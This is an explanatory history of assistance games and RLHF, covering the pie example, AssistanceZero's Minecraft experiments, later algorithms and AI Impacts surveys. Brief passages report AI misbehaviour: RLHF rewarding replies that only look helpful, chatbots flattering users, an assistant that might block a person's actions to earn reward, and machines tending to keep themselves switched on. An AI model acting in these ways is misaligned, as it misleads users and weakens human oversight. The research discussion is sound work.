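Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to add up the preferences of all humanity. Everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Accountants already work this way, helping clients with their taxes within rules that the clients didn't choose, however strongly those clients would prefer to pay less. The proposal moves the difficulty to the negotiation, where somebody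 has to decide who counts as affected and what happens if they can't agree.

Their criticism applies mainly to the word "preferences" in the first principle and weakens the second principle less. However people arrive at a standard for an assistant, they will write it down imperfectly and fail to anticipate some situations. An assistant that treats the written standard as evidence of what people meant, and asks when the two seem to differ, would still have an advantage over one that takes the standard literally.

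## Training on human feedback, and assistance games at larger scale, 2017 to 2026

Companies train their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not assistance games. Both methods address the problem that nobody can write down the right objective. In RLHF, a program learns a reward from people's judgements, and training then pushes the assistant to score well on it. In an assistance game, the assistant keeps learning what the person wants while it works for her.

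Before large language models, safety researchers had discussed a simpler plan. The LessWrong essay *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes it as running IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then training an AI system to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game addressed some of the plan's known problems. Laboratories later did use the internet as their record of human behaviour, but they trained models to predict it and got the reward from a much smaller source.

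### A reward learned from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, set out the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give every clip a score $r$ that explains these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

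This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so a clip that scores 2 points higher than another should be preferred about 88% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on the scores while the person keeps comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip or demonstrating one.

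Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL why human feedback is appealing. A handwritten reward function has to specify the right behaviour in every situation that could arise, while a person giving feedback only has to judge the situations in front of her.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. The full recipe has four stages:

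1. The model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This is pretraining.
2. It learns to imitate replies that people wrote as examples. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.
3. People compare several of its replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the score that the reward model gives to the replies, with a penalty for straying far from the fine-tuned model.

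People preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used nearly the same recipe for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and Anthropic published its own version that year. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues call this pipeline and its variants the dominant way to train general AI assistants. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac still described RLHF, with its thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side choices, as the conventional approach.

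Since 2022, laboratories have extended the method by having other models supply some of the judgements and, in mathematics and coding, by using programs that check answers or run tests. Companies disclose little about how they combine these rewards in their newest models. A test run by a program is still a fixed objective supplied to the machine, as in Russell's standard model, and the learned reward also stays fixed once training on it is over.

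### Where feedback goes wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues point to two weaknesses of RLHF. The people who judge replies can be mistaken, so training can reward an assistant for a reply that only looks helpful. And because they usually judge one reply at a time, training gives an assistant little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to sort a list of names without saying whether to sort by first name or surname, and a guess has a 60% chance of being right. A rater who knows what she meant gives a correct list 10 points and a wrong one 2, so guessing scores 6.8 on average. A reply that only asks which she meant scores 5, because it doesn't sort the list. An assistant trained on single replies therefore learns to guess. Over two turns, asking leads to a correct list, and the conversation scores 9 even if the user minds the delay and the rater deducts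 1 point for it.

The method tends to produce this result but does not have to. Raters can learn to prefer a good question to a bad guess, and researchers have worked on multi-turn versions of RLHF.

In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff depends on what the person really wants, so in theory it gains nothing by fooling her. In practice, someone has to supply the "true" reward during training, and the advantage depends on how well that reward matches what she wants.

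### Alice's pie

Shah was the first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and his co-authors included Abbeel, Dragan and Russell. He told TalkRL that the idea of assistance was not new and that the paper was meant to explain why it was so attractive.

The paper compares assistance with what it calls reward learning. A reward-learning system has two separate modules. One interacts with the person and estimates her reward function, possibly as a probability distribution, and the other acts to maximise the expected reward under that estimate. An assistant does both in a single module, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

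Their example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it first and ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home.

Suppose the right pie is worth 10 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and each hour of delay subtracts 3. The three fillings are equally likely, and the crust takes an hour.

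| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake now | 3.3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start baking | 7 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then add the filling | 10 |

A reward-learning robot can follow only the first two plans in the table. It has to finish learning before it acts, so it can either act on its present guess or delay all the work until it can ask. Shah said the best plan can't be expressed in that framework, because the module that acts can't ask questions.

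Combining the modules also helps the robot choose its questions. A household robot whose only task is to work out its owner's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, since all of these are questions about her preferences. A robot that also plans its own actions can see that it will need to know the dinner time tonight and will probably never need to know the hiding place, so it can put off that question unless an alien arrival becomes likely. An assistant can learn from what a person does during her day as well as from her answers.

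Assistance and reward learning are the same if the robot can only communicate in a first phase and can only act in a second. The apprenticeship games of the 2016 paper come close to this case. In their deployment phase, the robot acts on the average of its belief about the reward, as a reward-learning system would.

Shah also distinguished the subject of his paper, how a system behaves when it works for someone, from human feedback, which is a way to train the system. Developers can use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistant in Shah's sense, one that asks about the filling at the right moment, so RLHF and assistance games are not strict alternatives. A laboratory could also train an assistant inside a simulated assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

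### Why laboratories chose feedback

Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remain a poorly studied method for training AI assistants". They explain that researchers had solved only toy versions and had largely dismissed the method for anything complex because two difficulties seemed insurmountable.

One problem is planning under uncertainty, which is computationally intractable in general. The modified Bellman update of 2018 made this much faster but still handled only small cooking tasks. RLHF avoids the problem because its reinforcement learning optimises one known score.

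Solving an assistance game also requires a model of the human that predicts how she will respond to whatever the assistant does. If the model is wrong, the assistant may misread real people. RLHF also contains a model of people, the formula for comparing two clips, but it only has to describe how someone chooses between two finished replies, not predict what she will do next.

The amount of human time required probably mattered too. A rater can compare two replies in about a minute, and a company can reuse the comparisons to train many versions of a model. In an assistance game, the person reacts to the assistant, so old records go out of date as the assistant changes. Ten thousand games of 20 minutes each would take a person more than 3,300 hours, which is why researchers need a simulated person. RLHF could also be applied to models that companies had already pretrained. Shah told TalkRL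 that judging specific behaviours, rather than trying to specify a task across all possible behaviours, was perhaps closer to where deep learning was heading.

### A helper that can't see the blueprint

Laidlaw and seven colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, presented AssistanceZero at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They tested it in a block-building game based on Minecraft.

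The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A person and an assistant can move around, place blocks and break them. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house she is supposed to build. The assistant sees the world and everything she does, but not the blueprint, so the blueprint corresponds to θ. Both receive 1 point for every block that either places or breaks correctly and lose 1 for every mistake.

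The space of possible house designs contains more than $10^{400}$ goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. The houses used came from a collection that volunteers had built for an earlier project, with separate sets for training and testing, so the assistant only had to learn what houses tend to look like. It can help dig a foundation while knowing little about the goal, but it needs to know much more to help with decorations.

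Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper reduces the whole game to one planning problem. Laidlaw and colleagues used a narrower reduction, which Shah and colleagues had proved in 2020: once the human's behaviour is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is an ordinary POMDP. The method therefore doesn't work out how the human should behave. Laidlaw and colleagues also formally define the human's choices as depending only on the state of the world and her goal, although the 2016 result they cite for this lets her choices depend on the robot's belief as well. Without that dependence, she can't choose a block to correct a particular misunderstanding.

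### Why the standard algorithm learned to do nothing

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions, observes the reward and makes the successful ones more likely. It can easily build a house when it knows the design, but it failed almost completely in the assistance game.

If an untrained assistant places blocks at random and gets one in ten right, each block earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, while standing still earns 0. Early in training, the assistant therefore learns most easily to stand still. It could do better by learning to recognise the house, but PPO would have to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The signal is noisy because the reward includes points that the person earns or loses, which the assistant controls only indirectly, because even a sensible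 guess about the goal sometimes loses a point, and because a game can last 1,500 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several remedies, including rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warned that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing a block in order to place it itself. They tested 21 combinations of settings. The best assistant built only 7% of the house, and the worst undid more than it built.

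The table shows how assistants performed with a simulated person in 1,000 games with houses they had not seen in training. Each PPO row adds a change to the row above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
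| PPO, rewarded for its own blocks only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| PPO, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. The search requires the position that each move leads to and a way to determine who has won. In an assistance game, the next position depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal that the assistant can't observe.

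Laidlaw and colleagues' network therefore uses the history of the game so far to make four predictions, each from its own output, or "head".

- The policy head estimates which of the assistant's moves are promising.
- The value head estimates the total reward from this point on.
- The goal head gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house.
- The human action head gives the probability of each move that the person might make next.

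AlphaZero has only the policy and value heads because it is given the rules of the game. The other two heads replace those rules, which an assistant doesn't have. The goal head serves the same purpose as the belief in the 2016 game. It can't list $10^{400}$ houses, so it makes a separate prediction for each position. These predictions are enough to calculate the expected reward because the reward is a sum over blocks.

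To choose a move, the program repeats these steps many times:

1. It picks one of its own moves, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations, those that the policy head recommends, and those that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a move for the person at random from the human action head's probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting position, updates its prediction of the goal, and averages the reward over that prediction.
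4. When it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, it uses the value head to estimate the rest of the game, and passes the result back to the earlier moves.

It then tends to play the move it has simulated most often.

Because the prediction of the goal changes during the imagined game, the search can take account of what the assistant will learn. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a position in a wall should hold stone, so placing a stone there now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The person's next move will change this probability to 90% if she continues the wall and to 20% if she turns a corner. These figures imply a 5/7 chance that she continues. If the assistant waits, it places the stone only if she continues, which is worth 5/7 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.57 points. Waiting is therefore better if the assistant has a foundation to dig in the meantime, for the same reason that it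 is better to make Alice's crust first.

During training, the program plays many games with the simulated person. The policy head learns to match the results of the search, the value head learns to predict the total reward, and the other two heads learn from the actual goal and the person's moves. An extra penalty keeps the goal head from adapting too closely to the houses it saw most recently. In a separate comparison, the assistant built 25% of the house with this penalty and 18% without it. It built nothing useful without memory of earlier moves.

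AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO came from its training, not from the large amount of computing its search used before each move. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and picked moves with the policy head alone, the assistant did just as well.

### Which simulated person to train with

The quality of the trained assistant depends on the simulated person it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people, of three types. The first type maximises the reward by reinforcement learning, and one version of it is close to Boltzmann-rational. The second imitates recordings of real people. The third, called piKL, starts from the imitation and uses search to improve its moves while staying close to what people do. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people, and in half of the games an experienced player acted as the assistant.

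The table compares how well the main versions predict the moves of real people building alone (lower cross-entropy is better) and how fast each version builds.

| Builder | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

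The reward maximisers build much faster than people and do things that people hardly ever do. Assistants that trained with them did worst when paired with the other simulated people. This counts against the Boltzmann assumption, which most work on CIRL had relied on. The imitators predict people best, but their small errors accumulate over a long game, and they build too slowly. The piKL models predict slightly less well but build at about the right speed, and they produced the best assistants.

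Milli and Dragan found in 2019 that a model that predicts people better doesn't always produce a better robot. The Minecraft result is consistent with this and suggests one reason, which is that a model can predict each move accurately and still predict a whole game poorly.

### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their best assistant with two others, built with versions of the first two stages of a chatbot's training. The "pretrained" assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a builder would do next, and acted when it was confident, much as coding tools complete a programmer's line. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) assistant was the pretrained one, trained further to imitate the experienced human assistant in the recordings.

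A simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the SFT assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. This comparison favours AssistanceZero because it had trained with the same simulated person.

A study with 16 real people is a better test. Each of them built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

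| Assistant | Average rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the others. Nobody had programmed this response. The broken block was evidence about the blueprint, just as pressing the switch is evidence in the off-switch game.

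The SFT assistant's low rating may be partly due to having only nine games with a human assistant to imitate, far fewer examples than companies use to fine-tune language models. AssistanceZero relied on the same recordings for its simulated person, but it could get much more out of them by practising with that person any number of times.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an RLHF assistant in their study. They explain that RLHF normally trains one agent, while their game has two, and that a rater would struggle to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

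These are fair reasons for not copying the chatbot recipe exactly. But in the original 2017 method, raters compared clips of behaviour, and they could have done the same here with clips of the assistant at work, with the simulated person treated as part of the environment. AssistanceZero did better than imitation in this game, but it has not been tested against RLHF. The gain was also measured in a world with precise rules and a reward that a computer can calculate exactly.

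### From blocks to chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues only outlined how to train a language model in this way. The actions would be messages between a user and an assistant, and the hidden goal would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the user. After the conversation, another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

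An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would have less reason to deceive the simulated user, because that would not fool the judge. For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass, so the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had not noticed.

Under this proposal, whoever collects the task descriptions must get the prior right, and the judge must get the true reward right. A judge that favours long answers will train an assistant to write long answers, however uncertain the assistant is about the task.

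The simulated user is also hard to get right. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a model trained as an assistant writes clear, cooperative messages when it plays the user, while real users are often vague and inconsistent. In a coding example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the user, stated its needs so directly that the assistant solved the problem easily. An assistant that practises with users like this may never learn when to ask a question, just as the Minecraft assistants learned less from partners who built too well. To address this, the project trained a model called UserLM-8b specifically to behave like a user. Another group took up the same problem in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which cites AssistanceZero and used computing time from the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

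The training experiment closest to the proposal is *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, from October 2026. A language model invents what a user wants, a simulated user talks with the assistant, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant over several turns. All the assistants trained this way did better than the one they started from in an evaluation of 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements.

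The reward in this experiment is the average rating over the conversation's turns, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal rewards the assistant for achieving the hidden goal. The experiment is therefore closer to RLHF with a simulated user and a longer time horizon than to an assistance game. An assistant could still score well by satisfying the simulated user without solving her problem.

Some of the same researchers have moved away from inferring goals. Shallow Review's list of recent AI safety work, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, includes *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Dragan is an author of the second. In both, the assistant aims to increase a person's ability to bring about whatever she wants, so it doesn't have to work out what that is.

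### How close two learners can get

The 2016 paper left open how a person and a robot with no prior agreement could arrive at a good pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with a proof for a repeated version of the game. The paper, which Russell co-authored, appeared at ICML 2026.

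In each round, the person sees θ, which represents what she wants this time, and takes one action. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then see the reward, and a new round begins with a new θ. Showing the assistant the reward is an important change from the 2016 game, which would be trivial if the robot could see it. Here, θ may be different in the next round, so the reward shows only whether the last response was good, not what to do next.

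For example, suppose a person can tell an assistant which drink to bring only by tapping the table once or twice, and wants tea in half of all rounds, coffee in 30% and cocoa in 20%. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With two signals, the pair can cover only two drinks, so their best possible average is 0.8, with one signal for tea and the other for coffee. They also have to agree on which signal means which drink.

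The number of policy pairs grows exponentially. With ten actions each and 20 possible wishes, the person has $10^{20}$ policies and the assistant $10^{10}$, which makes $10^{30}$ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoided searching through them by treating the signals as a menu. Each entry pairs an action by the person with a response by the assistant, and the person picks the entry that suits her best. A longer menu is never worse, but each addition helps less when the menu is already long. Adding coffee to an empty menu is worth 0.3, but less if the menu already has a drink she likes almost as much. Mathematicians call this property submodularity and have good approximate methods for it.

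These methods guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The fraction can be derived simply when any *k* entries may go on the menu. If the program always adds the entry that helps most, each addition closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best menu. After *k* additions, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original, which approaches 1/e as *k* grows. The assistance game allows only one response to each signal, so it needs a more elaborate method, but the fraction is the same.

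Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists think RP = NP is false. It would mean that fast randomised methods exist for thousands of hard problems for which nobody has found any. The limit applies to the worst case, and in the tea example a computer can easily find the best menu by trying all of them.

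To learn without an agreement, the person runs the full calculation on her own past wishes, follows her half of the result, and rarely changes her signals, while the assistant adapts quickly to whatever signals she is using. Their total shortfall, measured against 63% of the reward from the best fixed pair of policies, grows roughly in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ over *T* rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If they begin with a shared codebook that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, which is about the best possible.

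The guarantee becomes useful only after a very long time. With three actions each, the bound for players without a codebook falls below 0.1 per round only after about 100 trillion rounds, if its unspecified constant is 1. Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, and real pairs may learn much faster. A deeper limitation is that the person has to follow an algorithm too, so Hadfield-Menell's objection that nobody can plan on H's behalf also applies here. The proof also assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect what the person will want later, which rules out the kind of influence Russell worries about in social media.

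### Solving the game in one round

Lazarski and Fisac, also in July 2026, took the opposite approach and looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. They traced the failure of the literal robot in their block-building example to a general limit on what a robot can infer if it assumes the person is simply doing the task. Suppose the person's goal has *k* equally good first moves, and a rival goal has *m*, which include all of hers. If the robot's initial probability for her goal is *b*, then even if she never makes a mistake, her move can raise it only to

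$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

In the block example, *m* is 2 and *k* is 1. Whenever *b* is less than one third, the result stays below one half and the robot builds the wrong shape, whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fisac's pragmatic robot gets past this limit by modeling a person who is teaching a slightly unpredictable literal robot. If the literal robot always built the wrong shape, neither of the person's moves would be better than the other, so her choice would reveal nothing about the shape she wants. With some randomness, one move makes the right shape slightly more likely, which is enough to make her choice informative. At the level of randomness they use, and with a person whose reliability is β = 5, her move raises the probability of the shape she wants from 0.25 to about 0.86, compared with 0.4 for the literal robot.

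Their program first checks whether this method can solve a given game. If any move would be the best signal for two different goals, the program reports that the method doesn't apply.

This condition requires at least one separate signal for each goal, so there can't be more goals than actions. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses and about 20,000 actions, so no single block could identify the house. A typed sentence could if the person knows what she wants well enough to put it in one sentence, because there are far more possible sentences than blocks to place.

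## What changed among researchers after 2016

Every new algorithm for assistance games described so far had at least one author who had worked at Berkeley. Few outsiders took up the method, but they could still have accepted the problem it addresses, the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective. Evidence on this comes from a survey in May and June 2016, as the CIRL preprint appeared and months before the conference. Researchers asked several hundred machine learning authors what they thought of Russell's argument.

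### Russell's argument in a questionnaire

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the first round. They invited 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 replied. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's 2014 contribution to Edge on incomplete objectives, which included his summary that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then answered three questions:

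- Does the argument point at an important problem?
- How valuable is it to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI?
- How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI?

Of the respondents, 11% said the problem was not real, 19% said it was not important, 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% one of the most important in the field. AI Impacts took this as broad support for the case for AI safety. Respondents were much less positive about the value of working on the problem. 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems, and about 8% thought it more valuable.

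These answers are a baseline because the CIRL paper can hardly have influenced them. In 2016, more than half of the researchers who wrote such papers already thought Russell had a point.

AI Impacts asked a larger group the same questions in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. The table compares the answers at the upper end of each scale.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
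|---|---|---|
| An important problem ("very important" in 2023) | 34% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 13% |
| Harder than other problems | 23% | 36% |
| Much harder than other problems | 10% | 21% |

The share who chose one of the top two answers on importance rose from 39% to 54%. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Each person in 2016 received a random subset of the questions, but even if only 100 people saw this one, the standard error would be about 5 points, a third of the rise. If the fourth answer was worded more weakly in 2016 than in 2023, the true rise is probably larger.

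It is harder to tell whether anyone changed their mind. The 2016 round covered two conferences and the 2023 round six publication venues, so the groups differ. Turnover in the field is also high. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career, and if that was still true in 2023, about half of that year's respondents had started after the CIRL paper came out. These newcomers may have arrived with different views.

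They probably did not get those views from Russell and Norvig's fourth edition. The 2023 survey invited only researchers who had published at a top conference by 2022, and few students who used the book in a first AI course in autumn 2020 would have done so. Any effect of the textbook on published researchers would show up later.

The other two questions are a better test of CIRL itself. Russell had already explained why wrong objectives are dangerous, and the 2016 paper contributed a mathematical model that people could work on. If the model had changed the field's view, more researchers should have come to see the problem as worth their time. In 2023 they still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%. This may reflect a better understanding of the problem, since later work on CIRL also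 found difficulties that the first paper had left out, but one would not expect such a rise in a field that thought it had found a promising solution.

### The worry grew for other reasons too

Over the same years, researchers came to expect very capable machines much sooner. In each survey round, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, gave this a 50% chance of happening. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

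| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The estimated arrival date changed little in the six years after the CIRL paper, then moved 12 years closer between the surveys of summer 2022 and autumn 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Nothing in the CIRL literature from that interval could explain the change. A researcher who expects such machines in 20 years instead of 40 has a good reason to take Russell's argument more seriously, even without having heard of assistance games.

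Researchers' typical estimate of the chance of disaster hardly changed, even though the share who thought Russell's problem important rose by 15 points. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in the long run. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about outcomes of this kind in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

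One possible explanation is that many researchers had encountered the problem in their ordinary work by 2023. A chatbot trained on human ratings that flatters its users is doing what its training rewarded rather than what its makers wanted, and a researcher can see that this matters without expecting a catastrophe. The survey had no question about reasons, so this is a guess.

In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Support for more safety research also rose. In 2016, 48% thought society should prioritize it more, while in the 2024 round 72% wanted more or much more of it.

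Researchers can support more safety research and still worry more about misinformation than about wrong objectives. Among the 2024 respondents, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 77% for the manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario closest to Russell's. Portfolio also cites a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give a disaster a 10% chance and still name deepfakes as the main concern.

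These surveys have weaknesses as evidence about the field. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues compared respondents to the first survey with people who hadn't replied. Respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 and about 2,700 citations against 4,500, but Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. The funders of the 2016 survey included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both also supported the Center at Berkeley, although the invitations didn't mention the survey's topic. The 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

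### What researchers had heard of

Someone can agree with a paragraph by Russell in a questionnaire without knowing any of the research on it. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers about safety. According to *analyze transcripts*, a quantitative summary of the interviews, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Another account, *analysis of ai safety surveys for field building insights*, gives 39% for alignment. The interviews took place more than five years after NIPS accepted a paper whose stated purpose was to define value alignment formally.

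Gates also asked whether they would work on alignment. Some said they would need a more specific research question or incentives to take it up. Others had different interests and skills, felt too far from the forefront, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. CIRL was an attempt to provide a specific question. Its robots operated in grids and simulated kitchens, so it could not provide examples from real systems. Researchers who wanted such evidence had little until companies began training large models on human feedback.

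When Gates's project followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some may have said so out of politeness, but the figure suggests that many of them had never heard the arguments set out at length, although the main paper, *Human Compatible* and the textbook had all been available for years.

Severin Field found a similar gap three years later in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Russell's remark about fetching the coffee is the best-known short statement of that idea.

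The experts in Field's survey fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic concepts, and Field concluded that explaining these better would help. That may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who find a worry implausible have little reason to read about it.

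### Where the authors went

The 2016 paper's influence is easier to trace through people. Its first author, Hadfield-Menell, joined MIT's faculty in 2021 and set up the Algorithmic Alignment Group there. In 2023 he and Dragan were among about thirty people who wrote a long survey of what can go wrong with RLHF, so two of the game's inventors have also been prominent critics of RLHF, the method that companies chose.

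Dragan worked on self-driving cars at Waymo alongside her post at Berkeley, and by early 2024 she was leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where Rohin Shah also works. Her appointment is the strongest sign of acceptance outside universities, because it put an author of the CIRL paper in charge of safety work at one of the largest AI developers, a company that trains its models on human feedback. Her later work on assistance games, including AssistanceZero, came from Berkeley.

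In 2017 Abbeel co-founded Covariant, a company whose software lets warehouse robots pick up objects they have not seen before. He moved to Amazon in 2024, when it licensed Covariant's models. Russell stayed at Berkeley as head of the Center, and in July 2023 he argued for AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee.

Several younger co-authors of the follow-up papers now run their own groups. Jaime Fisac, who led the work on pragmatic robots, has continued it at Princeton. Adam Gleave, who worked with Rachel Freedman on the off-switch game, co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. This is a good record of placing people for a model with so few independent users. It is partly due to the Center's money and Berkeley's reputation, which would have helped Berkeley's doctoral students find good posts whatever they had written about.

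### Safety at the main conferences

The CIRL paper's keywords did not include safety in 2016, but authors submitting similar work to the large machine learning conferences can now choose a category for it. NeurIPS offered "Safety in machine learning" as a primary area in 2024. In 2025, ICLR listed alignment and safety together with fairness and privacy, and ICML had separate headings for alignment and safety.

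Raw paper counts would exaggerate the change because the conferences grew. NeurIPS accepted 3,218 papers in 2023, nearly six times as many as in 2016, so a subject that kept the same share of the programme would also have nearly six times as many papers.

At these conferences, "alignment" has also come to refer mostly to ways of training language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2023, trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. As in RLHF, the learning happens before the model works for anyone. The subject that became respectable is therefore closer to Christiano and Leike's 2017 paper than to Hadfield-Menell's.

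### Respectable, or absorbed

The CIRL paper may have helped to make alignment a respectable research problem. The best evidence comes from the years before ChatGPT, when commercial interest can't explain much of the change. Most of the safety papers that Krakovna picked out at NIPS 2016 appeared only in workshops. Over the next two years, the Berkeley group published follow-up papers in the main programmes of IJCAI, NIPS and ICML. Several doctoral students wrote theses on a long-term worry and published the chapters at ordinary conferences. When companies later wanted people to run safety teams, some of those students and their supervisors were available. The CIRL paper plausibly made this easier by giving them a shared problem and notation, but nobody can say how many would have done the same work without it.

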